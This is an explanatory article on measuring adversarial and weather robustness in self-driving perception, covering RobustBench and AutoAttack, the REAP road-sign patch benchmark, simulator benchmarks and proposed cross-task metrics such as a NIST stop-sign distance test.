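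A result may not stay valid after a software update, which can remove a weakness or introduce one without visibly changing the car. Each result therefore needs a software version and a date as well as a model name. Repeating the same tests after each update would show whether the weakness was gone, but an outside team would need access to the car for years. The maker already has the vehicles and the older software. It could also compare the car's internal readings with its behaviour, and report the failure rate for unaltered signs alongside the rate under attack.

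The results also don't necessarily apply to robotaxis. The Tencent, McAfee and phantom tests involved driver-assistance systems, which a person is supposed to supervise, and Mobileye said it had not designed the camera in McAfee's test specifically for fully autonomous driving. A robotaxi may have more sensors and better maps, which could make it harder to fool. But if it is fooled, nobody is in the driver's seat to brake, so Tesla's main argument for dismissing the lane test, that the driver can take over, no longer applies.

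## Shared benchmarks, from image classifiers to driving perception

Every team that tests a production car chooses its own stickers, roads and definition of success, which makes the results hard to compare. Research on image classifiers had a similar problem until 2020, when researchers set up a public leaderboard with one measure and one standard set of attacks. Other groups have tried to build shared tests for driving, but each test covers only part of the problem.

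### Robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of images a classifier still labels correctly under attack. For N images and a limit of ε on every pixel value,

robust accuracy = (1/N) × the number of images xᵢ for which f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where f is the model and yᵢ is the correct label. A single harmful δ is enough for an image to count as lost.

Nobody can try every δ, and Croce, Flammarion and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that finding the exact value is computationally intractable in general, even for very simple networks. Researchers therefore run attacks and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. This gives only an upper bound, because a better attack may succeed on images where the first one failed, and a weak attack makes any model look robust.

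Suppose a model labels 90 of 100 images correctly. One attack fools it on 30 of those 90 and another on 25, with 10 images in common. Robust accuracy appears to be 60% when tested with the first attack alone and 65% with the second alone. Together the attacks fool the model on 45 images, so its robust accuracy is at most 45%.

### AutoAttack's four attacks

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks into a test called AutoAttack. An image counts as lost if any of the four succeeds:

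- **APGD with the usual loss** is a version of projected gradient descent. It takes 100 steps in the direction that increases the model's error and halves the step size when progress slows.
- **APGD with a new loss** works in the same way but aims at nine wrong labels in turn.
- **FAB** looks for the smallest alteration that changes the label, also with nine wrong labels as targets.
- **Square Attack** is a black-box attack. It makes random changes, keeps those that help, and stops after 5,000 queries.

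The settings are the same for every model, so a team that tests its own defence can't weaken the attack by choosing them badly.

The new loss solves a problem with the usual loss, cross-entropy, whose gradient can vanish and leave the attack with no direction to follow. A classifier gives each label a score, z, and converts the scores into probabilities. Cross-entropy is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct label. If the model is extremely confident in that label, p is almost 1 and the gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 can cause this without changing any of the model's decisions.

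In its basic form, Croce and Hein's loss is

DLR = −(z_y − max z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z_y is the correct label's score, the maximum is over the wrong labels, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. If every score is 1,000 times larger, the factor cancels out. One model in their tests labelled 81% of unaltered images correctly. The attack with the usual loss reduced this only to 80%, while the one with the new loss reduced it to 41%.

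Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models whose designers had published a robust accuracy. The attack produced a lower figure for all but one model, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them. The table shows four of the models for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories such as cars and deer. For these four, the attack could change each pixel value by at most ε = 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range.

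| Defence | Published robust accuracy | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation training | 68.7% | 36.45% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 66.9% | 26.93% |
| Adversarial training with extra unlabelled images | 62.5% | 59.53% |
| Standard adversarial training from 2018 | 47.04% | 44.04% |

The first two had the best published figures of the 25 models tested at this limit. Under AutoAttack, both did worse than the 2018 method, which simply trains a model on adversarial examples. The designers may not have been careless, since Croce and Hein found that even researchers who tried to follow the published guidelines could get the evaluation wrong.

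### The RobustBench leaderboard

Croce and colleagues' leaderboard ranks models using AutoAttack. The team runs the attack itself instead of relying on results from the models' designers, who have to publish a paper and share the trained model. Three types of model can't enter: those whose gradients are mostly zero, those that make random choices, and those that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image. These features often defeat standard attacks without making the model more robust.

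AutoAttack can fail too. One warning sign is that its black-box attack, Square Attack, does better than its white-box attacks despite having less information. The leaderboard flags a model if Square Attack lowers its score by more than 0.2 percentage points compared with the other three attacks. One flagged model had a published robust accuracy of 52.4% but scored 18.5% under AutoAttack. Running Square Attack 30 times from different random starts reduced its score to 7.4%.

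Croce and colleagues also accept results from adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat one particular defence. The first model to lead their CIFAR-10 ranking at ε = 8/255 had a robust accuracy of 59.53%. In April 2026, the top score on RobustBench was 73.71%, from a model trained with 300 million synthetic images. The second-place model scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an adaptive attack had reduced this to 73.10%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) calls this second model the most robust because it compares models only by their AutoAttack scores. No model on the RobustBench leaderboard was more recent than 2024, so the leaderboard may no longer show the best that researchers can do.

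The leaderboard understates how much accuracy robust models lose on unaltered images. Its top model labels 93.68% of these images correctly, compared with 94.78% for the only ordinary model on the list, which has a robust accuracy of zero. But the best ordinary models reach 99.5%, which is 5.8 percentage points above the top robust model. Across all 98 robust models, Bunzel found an average gap of 12.0 points to the best ordinary model and 7.6 points to ordinary models with the same or a similar architecture.

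Whether that price is worth paying depends on how common attacks are. If an attacker alters a share q of the images, a model with ordinary accuracy a and robust accuracy r gets (1 − q)a + qr of them right. Assume that the best ordinary model gets every attacked image wrong. It then does as well as the leaderboard's leader when

(1 − q) × 99.5 = (1 − q) × 93.68 + q × 73.71,

which gives q ≈ 7%. If attackers alter fewer than one image in 14, the ordinary model makes fewer mistakes. The attacked share of road signs is presumably far below that. However, this calculation treats all mistakes as equally harmful, and an attacker can choose the junction where a mistake does the most damage.

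A robust accuracy score also applies only to the dataset and limit used to measure it. At the same ε of 8/255, the best score for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories, is 42.66%, according to RobustBench. In Croce and Hein's tests, one CIFAR-10 model's robust accuracy was 6% at 8/255 but 43% when they halved the limit. Stickers don't fit this kind of limit. Croce and colleagues listed patches as a possible later addition and suggested that the same approach could work for tasks such as segmentation. They also warned that a good score does not guarantee that a model is safe in the real world.

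### Patches on real road signs

*REAP*, short for "realistic adversarial patch", is a benchmark for patches on road signs. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) built it to combine the realism of a physical test with the scale of a digital one. They took 8,433 street photographs containing 14,651 signs and worked out how a patch would look on each sign. The attacker in their tests knows the detector's internals and designs one patch for each type of sign, so the same patch has to work on every stop sign. The attack succeeds if the detector misses the sign or gives it the wrong label.

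The benchmark adjusts each patch in two ways. The first tilts and scales it to match the angle of the sign. The second adjusts its brightness and contrast with the formula

P′ = αP + β,

where P is a pixel value in the designed patch, α sets the contrast and β the brightness. The team estimated both by comparing the sign in the photograph with a standard picture of that sign. For example, a sign in shade might have α = 0.3 and β = 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. A white pixel then becomes 0.4 and a black one 0.1, so the patch keeps less than a third of its contrast.

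To check the method, the team photographed 11 real signs in four settings, with and without a patch, and compared the real patches with their digital versions. Fully adjusting for angle placed the corners more accurately than simpler methods did. The comparison shows that the digital patches look roughly like the printed ones, but it doesn't establish that they would fool a detector as often.

Hingun and colleagues compared the results with a simpler test, like those in many earlier papers, by pasting an artificial sign onto random backgrounds. For the comparison they used REAP-S, a version of the benchmark that sorts the signs into 11 groups by shape and size. The table gives the success rate among signs that the detector found without a patch.

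| Patch | Detector | Artificial signs | Real sign images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 inches | Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% |
| 10 × 10 inches | YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% |
| 10 × 10 inches | DINO | 56.9% | 28.0% |
| Two of 10 × 20 inches | Faster R-CNN | 99.6% | 82.0% |
| Two of 10 × 20 inches | YOLOF | 100.0% | 86.1% |
| Two of 10 × 20 inches | DINO | 96.4% | 83.5% |

With the small patch, the attack's success rate was roughly twice as high in the artificial test. The test also did not reliably predict which types of sign were easiest to attack. Lighting explains much of the difference. When the team left out the lighting adjustment, the success rate rose by 23 percentage points for YOLOF and 14 for Faster R-CNN. The adjustment for angle had a smaller effect.

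Hingun and colleagues conclude that patch attacks are less effective than researchers had believed. That holds for the small patch but not for the two large ones, which fooled all three detectors on more than 80% of signs. On a 36-inch stop sign, the small patch covers about 9% of the surface and the large ones about 37%. The team argues that people would notice patches that big, though they may mistake them for graffiti.

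Adversarial training reduced the small patch's success rate from 39.2% to 5.1% on Faster R-CNN and from 28.0% to 0.1% on DINO. The DINO figure needs some caution, because on the main version of REAP, which has 100 types of sign, the trained model missed 9.4% of signs without a patch but only 1.8% with one, so the patch made signs easier to find. The team suspects that the model had overfitted to the patches it saw in training and may have learned that a patch usually means there is a sign behind it. The team tried stronger attacks and still found the model robust, but called this conclusion tentative because the result was so surprising.

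### Several tasks in one simulator

Street photographs limit a test to scenes that someone has recorded. *CARLA-GeAR* (Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues, 2022) instead uses the driving simulator CARLA, where researchers can place objects and cameras wherever they like. The tool creates sets of images with an adversarial patch on a billboard or the back of a truck. Researchers can use these images to test a model or compare defences. The project page lists four tasks: segmentation, object detection, three-dimensional detection from a pair of cameras, and depth estimation from a single camera.

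This lets researchers put the same kind of attack in the same kind of scene for four tasks, but the results still have no common unit. Later proposals try to supply one.

Hingun and colleagues object that building varied scenes by hand in a simulator takes a lot of work and that the images look less realistic. Lighting alone changed their own results by up to 23 points, so differences between simulated and real light could matter as much as the choice of attack.

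*Benchmarking the Physical-world Adversarial Robustness of Vehicle Detection* (2023) also uses CARLA, but tests whether a detector can find other vehicles. Its dataset, DCI, has one part with views from all directions and another that covers particular scenarios in more depth. The paper tests three detectors against three attacks and notes that there was no widely accepted benchmark for such attacks at the time. Adding DCI results to CARLA-GeAR results wouldn't fill that gap, because a detector that copes with an adversarial pattern on a car may still react to one on a billboard.

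### Weather and other natural corruption

Another group of benchmarks tests how well models perform under natural corruption, such as snow, darkness, blur or sensor noise. *Team Samsung-RAL* (2024), a report on an entry to a robustness contest, describes several of them. One covers three-dimensional object detection, with 27 types of corruption for LiDAR and cameras. Robo3D covers three-dimensional detection and segmentation, and RoboDepth covers depth estimation.

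Natural corruption and attacks need to be scored differently. Natural corruption, such as snow, isn't chosen to fool the model, so a benchmark can apply each type to every image and average the results. An attacker looks for the one alteration that works, so robust accuracy counts only the worst case. Suppose a model reads a stop sign correctly under 19 of 20 possible alterations. The model is right 95% of the time if the alterations are equally common kinds of weather, but wrong every time if an attacker can choose among them.

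*Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), a survey of methods for making AI safe, suggests that robustness to attacks may be more a matter of security, while robustness to corruption is highly relevant to safety. This distinction helps in deciding which engineers should handle a problem, but it is less useful for rating harm, because a car that misses a stop sign is just as dangerous whether a sticker or fog caused the error.

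Robustness to attacks and robustness to corruption are related. Croce and colleagues found that classifiers trained against attacks also tended to do better on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10. *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports that a driving model trained against attacks planned more accurate paths under six types of corruption, including snow and frost, than a version without such training. Still, neither result lets anyone calculate a model's robustness to an adversarial patch from its results in snow.

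*RoboDriveVLM* (2025) extends corruption testing to vision-language models that plan a car's path. It applies each corruption at three levels and measures how far the planned path is from the reference path and how often it leads to a collision. The table shows one model's results in the dark, averaged over the next three seconds of driving.

| Darkness | Average path error | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
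| None | 0.39 m | 0.14% |
| Easy | 0.39 m | 0.14% |
| Medium | 0.40 m | 0.14% |
| Hard | 0.91 m | 0.46% |

The model's performance hardly changed at the first two levels, but at the third its path error more than doubled and its collision rate more than tripled. The average path error over the three levels, 0.57 metres, is not representative of any of them. A benchmark with a different "hard" level could therefore give the same model a much better or worse average.

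*RoboDriveVLM* also proposes its own model, which first adapts to the corruption by processing part of the test data. This cut the average path error under corruption by half and collisions by 31%. A car might reasonably adapt to rain this way after driving in it for a while, but a model that has already processed part of the test data has an advantage over one that hasn't, so the two shouldn't be ranked together. Croce and colleagues exclude defences that adapt during a test from their leaderboard and say these would need their own standard evaluation.

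### Benchmarks that let the car drive

Shen and colleagues simulated three stop-sign attacks in PASS, an open-source platform they built so that other groups could test attacks on a whole driving system. PASS can record both what the detector misses and whether the car stops, so the team could compare the two for each attack.

RobustE2E, a 2024 benchmark for end-to-end driving models, includes both digital attacks and natural corruption. Most of its tests use recorded data, with closed-loop driving only in case studies. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) evaluates attacks with the CARLA Leaderboard, an existing public ranking of driving systems in the CARLA simulator. This lets researchers attack software that others have already tuned to drive well, instead of building their own driving system.

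*SafeBench* (2022) also tests driving in a closed loop, but its scenarios instead vary the behavior of pedestrians and other vehicles, the road layout, and the traffic lights. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) likewise creates difficult traffic, using 500 recorded stretches of real driving as a base and making other cars cut in, brake suddenly, or get in the way at junctions. Two end-to-end models, UniAD and VAD, could handle steady driving but drove notably worse in this traffic.

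Both benchmarks belong to the literature on "adversarial" testing, but they don't use adversarial examples. If a car hits a vehicle that cut in front of it, its perception system may have identified that vehicle correctly but its planner reacted too late. A car could do well in such a test and still run a stop sign because a sticker kept it from recognizing the sign. Another car might recognize signs despite stickers but do poorly in the test because it responds badly when other drivers brake.

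### Why there is no single ranking

Even two versions of the same benchmark can give conflicting results. The table shows Hingun and colleagues' results for a 10 × 20 inch patch on the three detectors without adversarial training. A better result is a lower figure for missed signs and a higher mean average precision (mAP).

| Detector | Signs missed, REAP | mAP, REAP | Signs missed, REAP-S |
|---|---|---|---|
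| Faster R-CNN | 22.4% | 46.5 | 64.4% |
| YOLOF | 42.7% | 36.6 | 60.5% |
| DINO | 35.4% | 52.6 | 45.5% |

Faster R-CNN misses the fewest signs on REAP and the most on REAP-S. Subtracting the signs each detector misses without a patch doesn't change either result. On REAP, DINO has the best mean average precision (mAP), although it misses more signs than Faster R-CNN. The share of missed signs depends on the confidence threshold for counting a detection, while mAP averages over many thresholds.

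REAP and REAP-S differ in only a few ways. REAP has 100 types of sign and REAP-S has 11 groups, and the attacker could use five images to design each patch for REAP and 50 for REAP-S. Hingun and colleagues expected REAP-S to be easier for the defender, but all three detectors missed more signs on it. If changes this small can move a detector from first place to last, tests that use different objects, sensors and simulators are unlikely to produce the same ranking.

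The limits on the attacker have even less in common:

| Benchmark | What changes | What limits the change |
|---|---|---|
| RobustBench, attack leaderboards | Every pixel, slightly | ε |
| REAP | Part of a road sign | Patch size in inches |
| CARLA-GeAR | A billboard or the back of a truck | The area of the patch |
| RoboDriveVLM | The camera image as a whole | Level of corruption |
| SafeBench | Traffic and road layout | The range of scenarios |

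No value of ε corresponds to a 10-inch patch or to hard darkness. An assessor could treat two limits as equivalent if they reduced a model's accuracy equally, but another model might need a different conversion. For instance, a model trained against slight changes to every pixel would probably withstand a larger ε without improving as much against patches.

Camera benchmarks also do not measure how much LiDAR helps a car that uses both sensors. A patch on a sign does not affect LiDAR, but LiDAR would not help the car read the sign. It might help a great deal if the patch hid a truck. A single score for the car would have to account for how often each situation arises, and none of the benchmarks includes data on that.

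Measured robustness also depends on how hard evaluators try to break the model. Hingun and colleagues normally designed one patch for each type of sign. When they designed a separate patch for every individual sign, the attack success rate against the adversarially trained Faster R-CNN rose from 5.1% to 16.0%. They also tried two published methods for designing patches on REAP and found little difference between them, but this is a narrower check than AutoAttack's four deliberately different attacks.

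A benchmark for cars modelled on AutoAttack would exclude most of them if it kept the leaderboard's entry rules. Because trackers ignore isolated misses, a slight change to one frame usually doesn't affect what the car does. The gradient is then zero almost everywhere, which breaks the rule against zero gradients. Many planners also search for the best path while the car is driving, which breaks the rule against optimisation. These features are there to make the car drive well rather than to defeat attacks, and some of them do make it safer. A fair test would have to include them and use an attack adapted to each car's software, as Wang and colleagues did when they redesigned published stop-sign attacks around braking distance. Two cars' scores would then differ partly because one team had found a better attack than the other.

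## Proposals for one robustness metric across perception tasks

A carmaker with the budget to harden only one model might have to choose among its sign reader, pedestrian detector and depth estimator. Benchmarks measure each model in a different unit, so they don't show where an attack would do the most damage. A common metric would let the carmaker compare the three and decide which to defend first.

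A common metric would also help regulators, because an authority that wants to require robustness needs something it can measure, and one measure for all perception tasks would be easier to write into a rule than six. In *Adversarial Attacks against the Perception System of Autonomous Vehicles*, a master's thesis supported by the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, Gao examined four sets of vehicle rules and found that none dealt with adversarial examples in any depth. UN Regulation 155 has only limited provisions on attacks against sensors. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, sets minimum sensor performance but does not explicitly require robustness to such attacks. ISO/SAE 21434 and EU Regulation 2022/1426, which covers fully automated vehicles, also lack detail on them. The thesis uses crash data up to January 2023, so later amendments may have narrowed the gap.

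### The share of performance retained

The simplest common metric divides a model's performance under attack by its performance without one. If M is the usual measure for the task and M′ is the same measure under attack, the share retained is

R = M′ / M when higher values are better, and R = M / M′ when lower values are better.

| Task | Measure | Without attack | Under attack | Share retained |
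|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign classification | Accuracy | 95% | 57% | 57/95 = 0.60 |
| Object detection | Mean average precision | 50 | 30 | 30/50 = 0.60 |
| Depth estimation | Relative error | 5% | 8% | 5/8 = 0.625 |

The depth ratio has to be inverted because 8/5 = 1.6 would otherwise look like an improvement. The three attacks are about equally serious on this metric. The effectiveness part of hiPAA uses 1 minus the same ratio.

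The result depends on whether the assessor counts successes or errors. A rise in depth error from 5% to 8% could also be described as a fall in accuracy from 95% to 92%, which gives 92/95 = 0.97. The sign classifier's error rate rises from 5% to 43%, so counting errors gives 5/43 = 0.12 instead of 0.60. If the detector's error is its shortfall from a perfect score of 100, counting errors gives 50/70 = 0.71. The depth model is therefore the most robust of the three when the assessor counts successes, but the detector is the most robust when the assessor counts errors.

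The ratio also favours models that performed poorly before the attack. A classifier whose accuracy falls from 60% to 57% has an R of 0.95, but it correctly classifies no more of the attacked signs than the one that fell from 95%. Publishing M′ alongside R would show this, but it would mean reporting two numbers instead of one.

Attacks with the same ratio can also differ greatly in danger. Suppose a detector finds 100 objects, of which 50 are distant parked cars and 50 are pedestrians within 15 metres. One attack hides 40 of the cars and another hides 40 of the pedestrians. R is 0.60 in both cases, although only the attack on pedestrians is likely to kill someone. An assessor could count each nearby pedestrian as ten distant cars. The weighted ratio would then be 510/550 = 0.93 for the attack on cars and 150/550 = 0.27 for the attack on pedestrians. This ranks the attacks more sensibly, but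 the scores depend on the assessor's choice of ten.

Gao's own experiment shows that a single ratio leaves out both the type of error and the strength of the attack. In a digital black-box attack on a traffic sign detector, 200 photographs went through ten rounds of alteration, and 59.9% of the detection results were correct overall. Missed signs made up 37.7% of the results, wrong labels 1.5% and invented signs 1.0%. Another detector could have the same 59.9% but mostly invent signs, which would make a car brake for no reason, rather than miss them, which would make it drive through junctions without stopping. The failure rate also rose from 27% in the first round to 61% in the tenth, so the overall figure combines results from weak and strong attacks.

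### One score for thirty defences

Lopez Pellicer and colleagues propose a single number that rates defences instead of models. Their Autonomous Systems Adversarial Defense Score (AS-ADS) grades a defence on four axes of suitability for use in a vehicle, so it can cover defences for cameras, LiDAR or path prediction.

| Axis | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time response (R) | Works only in batches | Long delay | Optimised, but short of real time on the vehicle | Real time on the vehicle's own hardware |
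| Adaptability to new attacks (A) | Fixed | Generalises a little | Partly adaptable | Resists unseen attacks |
| Interpretability (I) | None | Minimal logs | Scores or images | Explains its decision by examples or meaning |
| Efficiency (E) | High overhead | Needs a graphics processor | Usable after tuning | Light enough for the vehicle |

The score is the average multiplied by five and rounded to the nearest half:

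AS-ADS = 5 × (R + A + I + E) / 4.

A defence with grades of 1, 1, 0.5 and 1 scores 4.375, which rounds to 4.5. The stated range is 1 to 5, although four grades of 0 would give a score of 0.

Lopez Pellicer and colleagues scored 30 defences, half designed for autonomous systems and half from general computer vision research. Those designed for autonomous systems average 3.8, and the general ones average 2.7. Only one defence scored 5. It uses the context of a scene to find adversarial patches and paint over them, takes 11 milliseconds and draws 0.9 watts. Seven more scored 4.5 and another seven scored 4, so half the defences are in the top fifth of the scale. The review nevertheless concludes that only a minority are close to ready for deployment.

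None of the axes directly measures how much a defence reduces an attack's success. A filter that passes every image on unchanged would get 1 for real-time response and 1 for efficiency, because it is instant and requires no computation. Even with zeros for adaptability and interpretability, it would score 2.5. A published defence for road signs also scored 2.5, and one that removes adversarial changes with a diffusion model scored 2, mainly because it takes 2.3 seconds per image. Multiplying the grades instead would give the useless filter 0.

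The score partly reflects protection through its adaptability grade, but the evidence for that grade varies. The notes behind the top grade cite a mean average precision of 96.4% for one defence and a certified rate of 83.9% for another, PatchCleanser, which has a mathematical guarantee against patches up to a certain size. Elsewhere, the same review rates the adaptability of such certified defences as low because their guarantees hold only within stated limits, yet all three certified defences received a 1 for adaptability. A grade of 0.25 would lower PatchCleanser's score from 4.5 to 3.5.

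The boundaries between grades also affect the ratings. A defence that takes 27 milliseconds gets 1 for real-time response, while defences that take 28 and 143 milliseconds both get 0.5. Hardware may explain some of the difference in time, but at 30 mph a car travels about 0.4 metres in 28 milliseconds and 1.9 metres in 143.

The review publishes the grades for each defence, so readers can check the final scores. Two scores don't match the grades. One defence scores 3 in the main table, but its grades give 3.75, which the review rounds to 4 in other cases. Another scores 2.5, but its grades give 3.125. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues also recommend that future papers report running time, memory use and accuracy on standard datasets and attacks. Those measurements would make the grades less dependent on expert judgement, but they would also let engineers compare defences without the score.

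### A list of what to report

Gupta and Passerone (2026) survey attacks on vehicle vision in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*. To make studies comparable, they propose a benchmark that reports five groups of measures rather than a single number for robustness.

| Group | What a benchmark would report |
|---|---|
| Perception accuracy | Detection and tracking scores, precision and recall for each type of object, and errors in position, on clean, corrupted and attacked inputs |
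| Environmental robustness | Results by weather, light, visibility and severity |
| Adversarial evaluation | Attack success rate, limit on the alteration, transfer to other models, number of queries, and white-box and black-box results |
| Safety impact | Collisions, time to collision, emergency braking, lane departures and interventions in closed-loop simulation |
| System constraints | Delay, energy use, communication load, and compatibility with sensor fusion and fallback modes |

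They also call for each study to specify the model and its training, the alterations and their severity, the attacker's knowledge and access, the defences in place, and the number of trials, with a statistical estimate of uncertainty. Under this protocol, a study reporting a 0% violation rate would also have to report the number of drives used to calculate it.

For environmental robustness, Gupta and Passerone ask for curves that show how performance changes with severity, instead of single results. An average can hide a sudden failure at one level, as it did in the darkness test in *RoboDriveVLM*.

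Gupta and Passerone also tested an ordinary image classifier on one picture of a vehicle under different simulated conditions. Its confidence in the label "racer" rose from 12% to 73% when the surroundings were darker. With sun flares, it labelled the scene a planetarium. By the retained-share formula, the darker picture would keep six times the original confidence, which is not a useful measure of robustness. Gupta and Passerone present the pictures only as an illustration, since the model was never trained for driving.

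The benchmark is so far only a proposal for future research. The proposed list also leaves out the price of an attack and the effort of installing it. A carmaker could fill in all five groups and still not know whether an attack needs a printer or a $10,000 laser rig, so it would also need a feasibility rating.

Filling in the list would be a lot of work. A benchmark that varies cloud, rain, fog and two angles of the sun at three levels each, and combines them with four degrees of obstruction, would need 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenes for a single type of sign. With five levels each, it would need 12,500.

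### Recognising the sign in time to stop

In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, working at NIST, ran those 972 scenes in the CARLA simulator, then 1,056 more with harsher weather and more kinds of obstruction. They judged perception by whether a car recognises a stop sign while it still has room to stop comfortably.

The stopping distance in metres is the distance the car covers before it reacts plus the distance it needs to brake:

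d = s × r / 3.6 + s² / (250 × f),

where s is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction between tyres and road. At 30 mph (48.29 km/h) with a one-second reaction, a dry road with f = 0.75 gives 13.4 + 12.4 = 25.8 metres. On a wet road with f = 0.25, the distance is 50.7 metres. For the simulations, Vassilev and colleagues used 25.55 metres.

One proposed metric is the average confidence of five object detectors, run on the same images, that a stop sign is present. Any confidence below 0.20 counts as zero. To pass, the average has to reach 0.75 before the car is within the stopping distance and then stay at or above that level. A second measure, the spread in confidence between the detectors, is intended to show how sensitive perception is to the conditions. A small spread can be misleading, because the detectors also agree closely when they all miss the sign.

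In clear weather with nothing in the way, the average passed 0.75 well before the stopping distance. Vassilev and colleagues report that a significant portion of scenes went well, and that fog and a low sun were the most harmful weather conditions. The table shows six of the failures they describe.

| Scene | Average confidence at 25.55 m | Distance from which it stayed above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
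| Clear day, ambulance hiding part of the sign | About 0 | 13.55 m |
| Rainy night, ambulance hiding part of the sign | About 0 | About 12.5 m |
| Heavy rain and fog, tree hiding part of the sign | 0.70 | About 8 m |
| Clear day, sign with altered colour, contrast and texture | 0.40 | About 8 m |
| Altered sign, sun glare | 0.40 | About 8 m |
| Altered sign, fog and low sun | 0.02 | 11–12 m |

The cases in the table were picked as examples, so they don't show how often the detectors fail. The table does put an attack and a badly parked ambulance on the same scale, which separate benchmarks for attacks and natural corruption can't do. Some of the failures may not be due to the models, since no detector can recognise a sign that is hidden from the camera. Asking people to find the sign in the same images would show how much of the delay is due to the models.

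The distances could give a common unit, the number of metres by which perception is early or late, though Vassilev and colleagues do not propose it. With the ambulance on a clear day, perception was 12 metres late. The depth attack in the earlier example raised the error from 5% to 8%, which adds about 0.8 metres at a distance of 25.55 metres. Its retained share of 0.625 made it look about as serious as an attack that removes 40% of a detector's precision, but measured in metres it may be minor. The unit suits anything a car has to stop for, but not lane detection, where the danger is drifting sideways.

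Vassilev and colleagues weakened their test by using the dry-road stopping distance in every simulated scene, including those with heavy rain. A car that recognised the sign at 35 metres in the rain would therefore pass, although by their formula it could need 50.7 metres to stop.

Averaging five detectors also makes the result hard to apply to any particular car. If one detector misses the sign completely, the other four need an average confidence of 0.94 for the group to pass. If two miss it, the group can't pass, because the highest possible average is 0.60, even though a car that relied on one of the other three might have stopped.

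The criterion can also fail a car that would stop in time. A car at 30 mph that recognises the sign steadily from 20 metres fails because it is already within 25.55 metres. In the simulation by Wang and colleagues, the same car would travel about 2.7 metres in the four frames it needs to start a track, then 15 metres while braking, so it would stop before the sign. The difference comes mainly from the one-second reaction time that Vassilev and colleagues assume. This is cautious but not unreasonable, since they cite averages of 0.82 to 0.93 seconds for automated vehicles in California.

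They also made two runs with a real car driven by a human, with a person standing in front of the sign. At 25 mph, confidence was still zero at the stopping distance of about 19 metres and passed 0.75 only at about 13 metres. At 10 mph, it stayed above 0.75 from 28 metres to about 12, fell to 0.15 at 10 metres and recovered by 7 metres, just before the stopping distance of 6. The slower run counts as a failure because confidence dropped after reaching the required level. A production car with sign memory would probably have stored the sign long before the drop and stopped normally.

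Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one type of sign, that CARLA's images are not photorealistic, and that two real runs can support the simulations only qualitatively. The detectors were also trained on general photographs rather than driving data. The absolute distances therefore matter less than the method, which a carmaker could repeat with its own camera, software and brakes.

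### One number, a profile or the car's behaviour

The best argument for a single number is that buyers have to choose a system anyway, and engineers have to decide which weakness to fix first. If researchers publish only separate measures, each reader will combine them privately, with weights nobody else can inspect. A published formula at least lets others criticise the weights. RobustBench also shows that one number can improve a field, since the standard attack behind it exposed many inflated claims of robustness.

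RobustBench compares models on the same task, with the same images and the same limit on the attacker, and each answer is either right or wrong. Across perception tasks, the results depend mostly on how one measure is converted to another. Ranking three models by retained share gave different orders depending on whether successes or errors were counted, and no experiment can show which count is correct. A single number is therefore most useful when the task and the attack are already fixed, and least useful for comparing robustness across tasks, which is the purpose of a common metric.

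A profile of several measures avoids this conversion and also shows engineers where the problem is. A sign reader that works in fog but fails against patches needs a different repair from one that resists patches but fails in fog, even if their average scores are equal.

The drawback of profiles is that they often fail to rank systems. Suppose two systems are equally likely to score higher on each of five independent measures. The chance that either one scores higher on all five is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or one in 16. Real measures tend to be correlated, so clear winners would be more common, but a manufacturer could still advertise whichever figure suited it. One remedy is to set a minimum for every measure and reject any system that misses one. This gives a pass-or-fail decision without adding metres to percentages, although someone still has to justify each minimum.

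Measuring what the car does has the advantage that a collision counts the same whether it began with a missed sign, a wrong distance or a misplaced lane line. Trackers, sign memory and extra sensors also get credit in proportion to how much they help. Only a measure of driving could have shown that Zhang, Lou and colleagues' pixel attack did not make the planned routes less safe.

Measuring behaviour takes many test runs, however. To show with 95% confidence that an attack makes a car run a stop sign less than 1% of the time, a team needs 299 runs without a violation. Testing five attacks at three speeds in four kinds of weather would take almost 18,000 runs, and a software update could make the results out of date. The results also depend on the choice of roads and traffic, and they don't identify the component that failed. More than one measure of behaviour is needed, because a car that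 brakes for shadows may never run a stop sign. This is presumably why Gupta and Passerone list emergency braking alongside collisions.

These drawbacks matter less for approving a finished vehicle than for developing one. An authority has to decide whether a car is safe enough to sell, so measured behaviour is the most relevant evidence. An engineer choosing between two detectors needs results within hours, long before there is a car to drive. A profile serves that purpose better, particularly if it includes a test like the one at NIST that compares each detection with the distance the car needs. For this to work, someone would have to check that systems with better profiles drive more safely, because the stop-sign simulations give little reason to assume they do.

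### What standards and the EU's AI Act require

The official texts contain no common robustness score either. The most specific text for cars is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles: Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), which applies to safety-related systems with AI in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds. It addresses the risk that inadequate outputs, systematic errors or hardware faults in an AI component make the vehicle behave dangerously. It also describes properties of AI systems that a manufacturer can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains. The published summary does not mention deliberate attacks, although a wrong label caused by an altered sign would be the same kind of inadequate output.

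The approach in ISO's August 2024 draft is closer to a profile than to a single score. The draft's contents list includes clauses on choosing metrics and thresholds and on the role of numerical targets and qualitative arguments. Typical performance metrics for machine learning are in an informative annex, which offers guidance but sets no requirements, so two manufacturers could follow the document and report different measures.

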